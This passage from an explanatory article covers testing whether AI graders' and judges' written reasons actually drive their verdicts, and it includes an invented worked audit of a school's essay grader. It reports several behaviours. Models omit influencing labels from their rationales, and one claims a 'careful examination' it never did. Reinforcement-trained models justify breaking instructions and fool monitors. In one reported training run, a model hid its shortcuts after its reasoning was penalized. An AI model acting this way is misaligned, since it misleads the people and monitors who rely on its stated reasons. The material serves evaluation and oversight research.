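Comparing the judges' rationales with the annotators' written reasons was more informative. By an automatic measure, the rationales covered 36% to 39% of the annotators' reasoning when the verdicts agreed, and 21% to 23% when they didn't. But two people can prefer the same essay for different good reasons, and Mikhailov and colleagues did not check this measure against human judgment. Only one annotator labeled each pair, so some of the judges' "wrong" verdicts may be defensible.

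### When the second reader doesn't need the reasons

Checking written reasons against a verdict is of little use if the reasons state the verdict. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had AI agents judge whether simulation code was physically valid, rate its validity from 0 to 10, and explain their answers. Another model then assessed 488 of the explanations. Because 89% of the explanations stated the rating, the researchers could not hide the ratings from this model, so they told it to disregard them. The agents stated their ratings partly because their instructions asked them to justify the rating as well as the yes-or-no answer. A school could avoid some of this by telling its AI grader not to state the verdict in its reasons.

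A check of written reasons against the verdict could also mask text that reveals the verdict. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), in which AI judges read each other's rationales with the scores hidden, replaces every number with a placeholder. In an essay grader's rationale, this would remove "8 out of 10" but leave "an outstanding essay". It would also remove the number of sources each essay cites, which is one of the grader's reasons. Mikhailov and colleagues instead masked wording that stated a preference. Their automatic reader then recovered 59% of the judges' wrong verdicts, down from 66% without masking, so most of what it used was in the reasons themselves.

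A second reader who sees the essays may grade them directly instead of relying on the written reasons. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of classifiers, programs that sort texts such as film reviews into classes. They chose test texts so that the classifiers were wrong on half of them, so a model that sorted every text correctly would have scored 50%. On several datasets, models that saw only the class names and no explanation scored above 70%, so they must have shared many of the classifiers' mistakes. Explanations improved their predictions only slightly.

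The researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" so that the explanations would be necessary. The winning explanation then revealed which name belonged to which label but contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

The school should therefore either withhold the essays from the second reader, as Mikhailov and colleagues withheld the responses, or measure how often the reader can name the winner without the written reasons. If the reader names the winner 75% of the time from the essays alone and 80% of the time with the reasons added, the reasons contributed only five percentage points.

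Scores are harder to infer than winners, since few readers could tell from four paragraphs of explanation whether an essay got a 6 or a 7. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses an auditor model that receives both the score and the explanation and judges whether the score reasonably summarizes the explanation, allowing for small differences. The auditor rejects explanations that are too vague to justify the score. This is more practical than inferring the score, but a reader who already knows the score may find support for it in text that would otherwise have suggested a different one.

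### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

An explanation can fit a correct verdict and still be false. Berman and colleagues made their invalid simulations by planting small defects in working code, so they knew what a good explanation had to mention. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, correctly called code invalid, 31% of its explanations missed every planted defect and 21% made a false claim about the code. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash always identified at least one planted defect. An AI model classified the explanations, but a human expert agreed with its classification on 18 of the 20 sampled.

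In one case, with reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected that the simulation's output had broken down and attributed this to the calculation of a shock speed. That calculation was correct, and the actual defect was a reversed sign elsewhere. The model had probably judged the code invalid because of the broken output and then guessed at a cause. Its verdict had a sound basis, but the diagnosis would have misled anyone trying to fix the code.

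In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in one of two answers and looked only at cases where the AI judge chose correctly. They checked whether the judge's rationale identified the error or just restated the choice. On harder pairs, 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales identified the error, compared with only 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, although the two models have similar general ability.

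The school could have the grader compare two copies of an essay, one with a misquoted source. If the grader picks the unaltered copy far more often than chance but praises its structure, which is identical in both, structure can't be the reason for those verdicts.

### Asking the question both ways round

Reasons should also carry over to other cases. If a grader prefers an essay because structure matters more than evidence, knowing this should help a reader predict its next verdict. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests this with related questions. In one comparison, seeing GPT-3.5's reasoning mainly increased how often GPT-4.1 made a prediction, from 61% of questions to 76%. The accuracy of those predictions rose less, from 73% to 77%.

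Mirrored questions are a stricter test, because the answer to one logically constrains the answer to the other. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether one place is south of another, and then asked the reverse. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction unless the places are at the same latitude.

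Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicted itself about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. In one, the stated reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. This time the stated reason was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable on its own, so a reader would have to compare the two to notice the inconsistency.

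A single contradiction could be chance, so the researchers took ten responses to each question and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. For the river and the salt flat, it was 99% on one and 37% on the other.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
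- The question it did worse on was one where that lean led to the wrong answer.

The latest version of the paper reports these rates for 4,834 pairs. The last column gives the share of flagged pairs in which the model switched arguments, as Gemini did, and omits models with fewer than 30 flagged pairs.

| Model | Pairs flagged | Switched arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 45% |
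| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 28% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no chat training) | 3.25% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% | – |
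| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% | – |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates don't describe current ones. The lowest rates are also hard to interpret. Earlier versions of the paper reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell after the researchers removed more questions that could be read in two ways. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, which is higher than the rate for nine of the sixteen entries in the table. Ambiguity could therefore explain all nine of those rates, but not GPT-4o-mini's 13.49% or most of the other high rates.

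Forcing models to answer yes or no also produced some contradictions. When Arcuschin and colleagues let models answer "N/A", ChatGPT-4o's contradiction rate fell from 0.49% to 0.06%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81%. Declining to answer may also explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when it had more tokens for reasoning. With 1,024 tokens, it failed to give a clear answer at least once on 27.1% of questions, compared with 6.5% with 64,000. On some questions, it declined to answer with the smaller limit but invented grounds for an answer with the larger one.

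The researchers call the pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization, which implies that the model leans towards an answer first and then finds an argument. Another possibility is that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons honestly from those facts to a different answer. In about half of the flagged pairs for a typical model, the facts changed but the type of argument did not. For example, a model might give the same film different release dates in its two answers. The model could be inventing dates to support its answer, like the false premises that Cox and colleagues produced by steering, or it could just be recalling them unreliably.

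In a median of 18% of pairs, the model cited the same facts but argued differently, which recall can't explain. Before any reasoning, a probe on Llama 3.3 70B also predicted about two-thirds of the variation in how strongly the model leaned towards yes or no on different types of question. This was the best of many probes, so the result probably overstates how well the method works, but it supports the idea that the lean comes before the reasoning.

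The school could ask its grader "Is the first essay better than the second?" and, in a new conversation, "Is the second essay better than the first?", leaving the essays in the same order. Answering "yes" to both is always a contradiction, so the school can catch it without knowing which essay is better. Answering "no" to both may mean that the grader considers the essays equal. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators called 13.8% of pairs tied on overall quality and 42.7% tied on relevance, while the AI judges chose ties far less often. The grader should therefore have the option of calling the essays equal.

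Another way to ask a judge the same question again is to have it score the answers separately. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* has a judge score each answer twice without seeing the other answer, averages the scores, and checks whether the answer with the higher average also wins when the judge compares the two directly.

For an argument with no natural reverse, the school can send one step back to the same model in a new conversation and ask whether that step is valid. Arcuschin and colleagues did this with competition math. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to find every exponent n for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It found a solution for n = 1, tried a single example for n = 2 that failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out all larger values. The final answer was right, but no such examination appears in its reasoning. When the step was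 checked separately, the same model called it invalid. The check works less well on a claim such as "structure matters more than evidence", because a fresh reader may find it reasonable.

### Criteria that follow the winner

Suppose the school finds that its grader praises concise writing in 41 of 50 rationales where the shorter essay won, and rich detail in 43 of 50 where the longer essay won. This looks suspicious, but the grader may be right every time, since some long essays ramble and others use their length well.

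To test whether the grader decides mainly on brevity, the school takes 40 pairs of essays and prepares a short and a long version of each essay, keeping the argument and evidence the same. The grader compares the short version of essay A with the long version of essay B. In a new conversation, it compares the long version of A with the short version of B. If it decides mainly on brevity, it should pick the short version both times, so A should win the first comparison and B the second.

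Suppose the same essay wins both comparisons in 24 of the 40 pairs. In 15 of these, the grader praises the winner as concise when it is short and thorough when it is long. A fair grader could value both qualities, but it would then have to credit the loser with them too. The school checks the grader's remarks about the loser and finds that in 12 of the 15 pairs, the grader called it padded when it was long and thin when it was short. No single standard for length fits both rationales, and reversing the lengths didn't change the winner, so the remarks about length can't be what decided these verdicts, though something else in the rationale might have.

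Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found the human version of this in *Constructed Criteria*, a study of hiring. Participants considered a man or a woman for the job of police chief, and the applicant was either streetwise or well educated. Participants treated whichever credentials the man had as more important for the job, though they did not credit men and women with different strengths. When they committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. The shifting criteria therefore helped produce the discrimination, rather than only justifying a choice already made. This fits Kunda's view that people give up a conclusion they cannot justify.

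Similar shifts occur when people decide legal cases in which they have no personal stake. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) had students rate several arguments, decide a libel suit that depended on them, and rate them again. The second ratings moved towards whichever side the student had chosen, a change psychologists call a coherence shift. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that premises and conclusions shape each other while a decision forms, so the winning side ends up looking stronger than the evidence warrants. On this account, the verdict isn't fixed at the start. A coherence shift is evidence that the verdict partly shaped the final weights, but not that the verdict came first.

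*What the Judge Argues is Not What the Judge Thinks* (Engel and Rahal, 2020) compares people's ratings of the arguments in a case with where they had looked while deciding it. In the first experiment, 139 students considered the case of a driver who sped through a village, braked for a cat, lost control and hit a homeowner's oil tank. A screen listed four points for the homeowner, such as the speeding, and four for the driver, such as the wish to save the cat. An eye tracker recorded how often and how long the students looked at each point. They then argued for an outcome, some as judges and some as lawyers for one side, and rated how much weight each point deserved.

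The eye movements and the ratings predicted the students' decisions about equally well, so neither can be mere noise, but the two were uncorrelated. In a second experiment, participants rated the points before and after deciding. Their ratings showed coherence shifts, which were also essentially unrelated to eye movements. Engel and Rahal conclude that people pay attention to counterarguments while deciding, then argue for their decision when they explain it. Despite the paper's title, the participants were not court judges, and gaze is a rough guide to thought.

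The school can measure coherence shifts in its grader by asking it to rate the importance of structure and evidence before it sees any essays, then again after each verdict. If its rating for structure rises after it picks the better-structured essay and falls after it picks the other one, the grader is fitting its stated weights to its verdicts.

### Traces of a cause nobody mentions

Searching rationales for admissions of bias often finds nothing. In *Value Leakage* (2026), AI graders chose among answers labeled with the names of the models that wrote them, and none of 1,500 outputs mentioned that the labels might have affected a choice. A rationale may still contain signs of an influence that its writer never mentions.

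Lu and Chen (2024), in *Motivated Reasoning in the Field*, looked for such traces in opinions by US circuit judges from 1891 to 2013. They trained language models to predict from an opinion's text whether its author was a Democrat or a Republican, and made a separate prediction from its citations to earlier cases. Courts assign these cases more or less at random, so judges from both parties should see similar cases on average. If party made no difference to the reasoning, the predictions should be right about half the time. They found that citations were slightly partisan throughout, while the text became much more partisan over time. Both were less partisan on panels with judges from both parties and as midterm elections approached, when judges may have expected more scrutiny.

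Lu and Chen define this predictability as motivated reasoning, which goes further than their evidence. A judge who sincerely reads the law differently will also write differently, and so will one who rules for different litigants. Their results are evidence that a judge's party is connected with the reasons the judge gives, but not that judges chose the outcomes first.

The school could use this method by removing every mention of the "expert" label from its grader's rationales and training a reader to guess which essay had the label. The reader might succeed just by working out which essay won, so the school should compare rationales in which the same essay won with and without the label. If the reader still does better than chance, the label has changed how the grader writes about the essay.

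### How training changes the text

These checks depend on the text keeping some trace of how the model reached its verdict, and training can weaken or remove that trace. Some graders learn from conclusion-first rationales, written to explain a verdict already given. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) trained essay graders to produce a level from 0 to 4 with a justification. The training examples came from a model that was given each essay with its correct level and told to explain why the essay merited that level. Graders trained this way learn what a good justification looks like, but the examples don't require them to derive the level from the justification.

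Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing wanted results, can make the model's reasoning misleading. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied models whose trained behavior conflicted with instructions they later received. The models wrote plausible justifications for breaking the instructions and played down the possible harm. Another model, used as a monitor, correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the final answer, but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. As this kind of reasoning became more common during training, the models fooled monitors more often. A second reader should therefore assess the essays before seeing the grader's reasons, and treat any later change of mind with some suspicion.

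Penalizing bad reasoning in what a model writes can hide it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like an improvement to someone who only read the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

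Training can also make reasoning more informative. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method that teaches models to admit when a cue has influenced them, which reduced undetected cases from 88% to 6%. They also suggest penalizing models for contradictory answers to mirrored questions. This would probably lower the rates in the table, but a model can become consistent without becoming faithful. It might settle on the same wrong conclusion however the question is asked, and defend it equally well both times. Mirrored questions like those used in training could then no longer expose the problem.

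## A worked audit of an AI grader

Each of these tests can mislead when used alone, so an audit should combine several, starting with the one that takes the least work. Suppose a school runs an open model on its own computers to compare pairs of exam answers. The example and all the grader's results are invented. The grader writes its reasons and then names the better answer. Every prompt labels one answer as an expert's and the other as a student's, and half of the prompts put the "expert" label on the first answer. The school suspects that these labels bias the grader because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels alone raised or lowered AI judges' scores.

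The school picks 400 pairs, and five teachers choose the better answer in each. All five agree on 200 pairs, which the school calls easy. They split three to two on the other 200, which it calls hard. The school divides the pairs before it runs any tests. Boppana and colleagues found far more early commitment on recall questions than on hard science questions, so a single average over all 400 pairs could misrepresent both groups.

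### Which tests to run first

| Stage | Tests | Extra runs of the grader | When to stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Hide the verdict from a second reader, and look for criteria that follow the winner | None | The reasons often fail to support the verdict, so the grader needs fixing first |
| Repeated queries | Resubmit the same prompts, then swap the labels | 800 | The school only needs to decide whether to remove the labels |
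| Control of the reasoning | Force early verdicts in both orders, and replace the reasoning with a case for the other answer | About 2,000, with controls | The school knows how far it can present the reasons as an account of the verdict |
| Weights | Train probes and steer the model | Thousands, plus specialist work | The school has found the mechanism it wanted to fix or monitor |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) divides access to a model into similar steps, from submitting prompts and reading the output ("black-box" access) to examining activations and weights ("white-box" access). Outside auditors often get only black-box access, which is enough for the first two stages.

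The school also needs to decide in advance how large an effect would matter. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares the share of verdicts that a cue changes with the share that an identical rerun changes, and calls the difference a bias only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above 5 percentage points. The school adopts the same margin. If the whole interval is above 5 points, it will remove the labels. If the whole interval is below 5, it will stop testing them, though other cues could still matter. If the interval includes 5, it will need a new, larger sample. It shouldn't keep adding pairs until the whole interval is above 5, because this makes a false alarm more likely.

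The text-only stage is mostly inconclusive. A second reader names the hidden winner from 94% of the rationales, but this could happen whether or not the grader's reasons came before its verdict. The reader also notices that the grader praises short winners for being concise and long winners for being thorough, so the grader may be shifting its criteria to fit the winner, but the text alone doesn't confirm this.

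### Comparing label swaps with reruns

Resubmitting the same prompts changes 32 of the 400 verdicts (8%), and swapping the labels changes 80 (20%). For a proportion p measured on n pairs, an approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives 0.08 ± 0.027 for the rerun, or about 5% to 11%, and 0.20 ± 0.039 for the swap, or about 16% to 24%. These intervals account for chance in which pairs the school picked, but not for systematic differences between those pairs and the answers it will grade later.

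The rerun rate depends heavily on the judge and its instructions. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found that rerunning GPT-4.1 changed 21.2% of outcomes, counting moves into and out of ties, while the overall score moved by only about one point. When the prompt asked for a verdict without reasoning, the rate fell to between 2% and 7%. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a single verdict from Claude Opus 4.8 matched the majority of eight runs 97.7% of the time. The school therefore can't use a rerun rate from another study. It also can't apply its own 8% rate to forced verdicts, which need their own reruns.

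The two intervals don't overlap, but comparing them ignores the fact that both rates come from the same 400 pairs. Close pairs are more likely to change in both tests. An unusual first verdict can also make both later verdicts look like changes, since the school compares both with that first run. It should therefore count what happened to each pair:

| | Changed after the label swap | Unchanged after the label swap | Total |
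|---|---|---|---|
| Changed on the rerun | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Unchanged on the rerun | 66 | 302 | 368 |
| Total | 80 | 320 | 400 |

If the two kinds of change were unrelated, only about 6 of the 80 pairs (8%) would change both times, but 14 did. An ordinary test for two separate samples assumes that the two kinds of change are unrelated.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs that changed in one test but not the other, and there were 84 of them. If the labels had no effect, running the swapped prompt would amount to another rerun, and these pairs should split about evenly. They split 66 to 18, which gives a test statistic of (66 − 18)²/(66 + 18), or about 27.4. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value this large less than one time in a million.

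The test shows that the labels had an effect, but the school also needs to know how large it was. The difference is (66 − 18)/400, or 12 percentage points. Its standard error is √(84 − 48²/400)/400, or about 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of 8 to 16 points. The whole interval is above the school's margin of 5 points, so the school decides to remove the labels. Treating the samples as separate would have widened the interval only slightly, to 7 to 17 points, but pairing can make a much larger difference. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which compares models before and after training, paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

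Nearly all of the effect is in the hard pairs. Among these, 57 changed only after the swap and 15 only on the rerun, a difference of 21 points (13 to 29). Among the easy pairs, the counts were 9 and 3, a difference of 3 points (−0.4 to 6.4). Because that interval includes effects above the school's margin, the school can't rule out that the labels matter on easy pairs.

With counts as small as 9 and 3, the version of McNemar's test matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios. They advise against the exact conditional test and the version with a continuity correction because both miss too many real differences. They recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. For the easy pairs, the exact p-value is 0.15 and the mid-p value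 is 0.09.

When the grader is rerun, 14% of its verdicts on the hard pairs change. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how rewording an instruction affects a judge, and doesn't interpret the result when the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. A noisy judge has less agreement left to lose, so a real effect can look small. By this rule, the school should set aside its result for the hard pairs, where agreement is only 86%. But the rule mainly guards against mistaking a real effect for no effect. Noise of this kind would tend to shrink the 21-point difference, so it doesn't account for it. If the difference had been close to zero, the school could not have concluded that the labels were harmless.

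Changed verdicts alone don't show that a cue went unstated, so the school also reads both rationales for each of the 80 pairs whose verdict changed after the swap. In nine pairs, at least one rationale gives the label as a reason. The labels caused about 48 of the 80 changes. Even if all nine pairs are among those 48, the grader left the label out of its reasons in the other 39 or so. If the labels caused only 31 changes, the low end of the interval, nine would still be less than a third. The school can therefore say that the labels influenced some verdicts and that the grader usually didn't give them as a reason.

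### What forced verdicts and opposite reasoning add

The school could now remove the labels and end the audit. It continues because it wants to send the grader's reasons to students and needs to know whether those reasons affect the verdicts.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict forced before reasoning matches the final one | 88% (83 to 93) | 61% (54 to 68) |
| Reasoning for the other answer changes the verdict | 15% (10 to 20) | 55% (48 to 62) |
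| Continuing from the grader's own reasoning changes the verdict (control) | 1% | 6% |

Corrected for lucky guesses (twice the match rate, minus 100%), the match rates of 88% and 61% suggest that the grader had settled 76% of the easy verdicts and 22% of the hard ones. These figures are probably a little low, because even a full rerun matches the first run on only 98% of easy pairs and 86% of hard ones. Treating those as the highest possible match rates gives about 79% and 31%.

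The school can conclude that the grader usually commits early to its verdict on easy pairs, without needing to write out reasons. On hard pairs, the school has evidence of this for only a minority of verdicts. Neither result means that the grader would have ignored a good reason to change its verdict.

The claim that the grader doesn't use its written reasons is harder to assess. On easy pairs, 85% of verdicts stayed the same despite an argument for the other answer. But the grader could still see both answers, and all five teachers had preferred the same one, so a good grader should keep its verdict when the argument favors the worse answer. On hard pairs, the argument changed 55% of verdicts, compared with 6% in the control. Written reasoning can therefore determine many of these verdicts, although the grader may not have needed its own reasoning to reach the original ones.

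The most suspicious verdicts are those that matched the forced verdict and also survived the opposite reasoning. On hard pairs, 122 verdicts matched and 90 survived, so anywhere from 12 (122 + 90 − 200) to 90 could have done both. The school has to check each pair to get the exact number, which is 64. In another 52 hard pairs, the final verdict differed from the forced one, and the opposite reasoning changed it. Those 52 are the best evidence that the grader's reasoning matters, though some of the changes will be due to chance.

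None of these results shows whether the grader shifted its criteria. To test this, the school would need to compare how the grader judges short and long versions of the same answers. Until it does, the pattern the second reader noticed is unconfirmed.

The school doesn't go on to examine the model's activations. A probe might help show when the labels take effect, but the school is removing the labels anyway.

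### Flagging individual verdicts

If the school bought a detector that reads each rationale and flags conclusion-first reasoning, many of the flags could be wrong. Suppose the detector catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of other verdicts. If one verdict in ten is conclusion-first, 40 of the 400 are real cases, and the detector flags 32 of them along with 36 of the other 360. Only 32 of its 68 flags, or 47%, are correct. That share would be 89% if half of all verdicts were conclusion-first, and 14% if one in fifty were.

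*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that look for fabricated citations, gives a more extreme example. If 2% of citations were fabricated, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct.

The school could still use the detector to estimate how common conclusion-first reasoning is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction that subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share flagged, then divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The detector flags 17% of verdicts, so the estimate is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. But the school must first measure the detector's error rates on verdicts it already knows were or weren't reached conclusion-first. If it used 100 of each, Lee and colleagues' method would give an interval from 0% to 19%.

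Finding such cases is the bigger problem, because nobody can directly observe whether a verdict came first. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi tested detectors against human judgments from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) of whether a model's reasoning was faithful. The best detector, a language model prompted to look for unfaithful reasoning, had an AUC of 0.782. Its AUC was 0.830 when the answer was right and 0.679 when it was wrong. The school's imagined detector would have an AUC of about 0.85, higher than any they tested.

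A common test removes one step at a time, and reasoning counts as more faithful the more the answer changes. This test did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.349. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so its answer hardly changes. A school that used this test to flag individual verdicts could therefore flag the better ones.

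If a student appeals, the school can rerun that pair many times with each labeling. If the student's answer wins nine times out of ten when labeled "expert" and only twice out of ten when labeled "student", the label clearly affects the verdict on that pair. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that two older OpenAI models needed an average of 11 runs for their majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 runs. Running every pair that many times would be expensive, but doing so for a few appeals would not.

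### When the tests disagree

Different tests of the same reasoning often give different results. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares its own measure of faithfulness with several others on one small model and finds correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.30. Averaging the school's results into a single faithfulness score would therefore hide what each test measured. The school should look for an explanation that fits all the results, then run a test that could rule it out.

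| Conflicting results | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The forced verdict matches the final one, but opposite reasoning changes it | The grader had a view but was open to argument, or it defers to any text in its reasoning | Insert an argument with an obvious factual error and see whether the grader still follows it |
| The forced verdict differs from the final one, but opposite reasoning doesn't change it | The inserted argument was weak, or the forced verdict was a guess | Use reasoning from a rerun in which the grader chose the other answer |
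| Swapping the labels changes the final verdict but not the forced one | The label affects the reasoning as the grader writes it | Give the grader reasoning written without labels and see whether the effect disappears |
| The reasons mention the label, but swapping the labels changes nothing | The grader noticed the label and disregarded it | Check that the interval rules out an effect large enough to matter |
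| A second reader can infer the verdict from the reasons, but the label changes the verdict | The grader can write good reasons for either answer | Rely on the label swap, since reasons can fit a verdict they didn't produce |

### Wording the finding

The school could report its results like this:

We tested the grader on 400 pairs of exam answers. Swapping the "expert" and "student" labels changed 20% of its verdicts, and resubmitting the same prompts changed 8%. Most of the 12 percentage point difference (95% interval 8 to 16) came from pairs on which teachers disagreed. When the label affected its verdict, the grader usually did not give the label as a reason. When we made the grader answer before reasoning, it chose the same winner as it did after reasoning on 88% of the pairs where teachers agreed and 61% of the others. Reasoning for the other answer changed 15% of verdicts on the pairs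 where teachers agreed and 55% on the others. We did not test whether the grader changes its criteria to suit the winner, and we cannot say which individual verdicts the labels changed.

The audit does not show that the grader rationalizes a fifth of its verdicts. That fifth includes verdicts that changed by chance, and a label can influence a verdict without settling it before the reasoning begins. The audit also does not show that the grader reasons honestly about hard cases, because a grader that follows an inserted argument may not have relied on its own.

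The full report should include:

- The model version, dates, settings and complete prompts, including the exact wording of the labels.
- How the school chose the pairs and divided them into easy and hard.
- How many verdicts changed in each test and in unchanged reruns of the same setup. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns.
- The counts for pairs that changed in both tests, in only one and in neither, so that others can repeat the paired test.
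- An interval for every subgroup. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, for example, Li and colleagues report that 67% of GPT-4o's correct verdicts on a hard subset had a supporting rationale, but the interval ran from 33% to 100%.
- The rule for deciding whether a rationale mentions a label, with examples, because this choice alone can change the acknowledgement rate, as *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* shows.
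- The number of ties, refusals and unreadable verdicts, and how the school counted them.
- Every test the school planned, including any that found nothing or that it never ran.

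## Designing a judge whose reasons shape its verdict

After its audit, the school removes the "expert" and "student" labels, so they can no longer influence the verdicts. But removing them doesn't make the grader's written reasons affect the verdicts any more than before. On easy pairs, the grader would usually still have picked a winner before it wrote anything.

The school could ask for reasons before the verdict, or fix the criteria and their weights in advance. It could also have the grader record evidence about both answers before stating a preference, then pass that evidence to a new conversation in which the model does only the scoring. All of these give the written reasons more influence over the verdict, which helps only if the reasons are good.

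### Verdict first or reasons first

Asking for the reasons before the verdict is the easiest design change, but there is little evidence that it makes verdicts more accurate. Chiang and Lee found no significant advantage for either order. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge agreed better with human annotators when it gave its score before its explanation. Because the researchers wanted only the scores, this order also cut the text needed per judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. A school that owes its students reasons would still need the explanations, so it couldn't save money this way.

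Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, had models check 500 factual claims against supplied evidence. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 69.7% of claims when it gave the verdict first and 72.5% when it gave the justification first. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 89.5% and 88.0%. Differences this small could easily be chance. Qwen3 also had its reasoning mode on, so it reasoned before writing either part.

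Switching on a reasoning mode has a clearer effect. Besides improving accuracy, it made the largest judge that Jayarao and colleagues tested, with 4 billion parameters, more consistent when they added irrelevant cues. Swapping the order of the answers left its verdict unchanged 91% of the time with reasoning on, compared with 83% with it off. Claiming in the prompt that 90% of people preferred one answer left the verdict unchanged 92% of the time with reasoning on, compared with 87% with it off.

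Reasoning improved consistency less when the added sentence named an answer's author as ChatGPT, Qwen3 or a human expert (91% to 93%). On the hardest chat comparisons, the closest match to the school's problem, consistency under these author labels fell slightly with reasoning, from 85.7% to 83.7%. A sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter affected verdicts about as much as the author labels did, so some of the inconsistency is probably noise that any added text would reveal.

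### A model that did worse when it had to finish its reasons

Devasier mainly studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a blank answer of fixed length and can fill in the positions in any order. In this study, it started with whichever word it was most confident about. The model can therefore settle the verdict before the justification, wherever the two appear in the answer. Even when prompted to give the justification first, LLaDA filled in the verdict within the first few steps.

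Devasier then blocked the verdict until the model had filled in a set share of the other positions. Accuracy was 86.2% with no delay and 86.6% with a 25% delay, which mostly covered formatting. It fell to 79.2% at 50%, 73.8% at 75% and 71.9% at 90%. The model often favored the correct verdict early, then reversed it as errors built up in the justification.

Two further tests help explain this. In the first, Devasier inserted the wrong verdict and had LLaDA write a justification for it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the inserted verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56%, the model rationalized the wrong verdict, usually through bad logic and sometimes with invented facts. For example, given the true claim that Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court after her confirmation on October 26, 2020, the model called the date wrong and gave September 26, although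 the evidence contained no dates.

In the second test, Devasier gave LLaDA these justifications with words such as "true" and "false" masked, and had it fill in only the verdict. Its verdict was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when people had written the justifications. LLaDA normally produced its verdict before its reasons, but when the reasons came first, the verdict depended heavily on them.

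The experiment tested one model writing justifications of about 48 tokens, and the delay forced it to fill in words in an order it would not otherwise have used. An ordinary model with room to reason at length may do better, as Jayarao and colleagues' judges did. The school should first use forced early verdicts to check that the grader's reasoning corrects more errors than it introduces, because giving the reasons more influence may not improve the verdicts.

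### Requiring reasons from people

Judges sometimes say an opinion "won't write" when they draft reasons for a ruling, find that the reasons fail, and change the ruling. In *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, Liu (2016) tested whether writing reasons first changed how sitting judges in Zhejiang, China, ruled.

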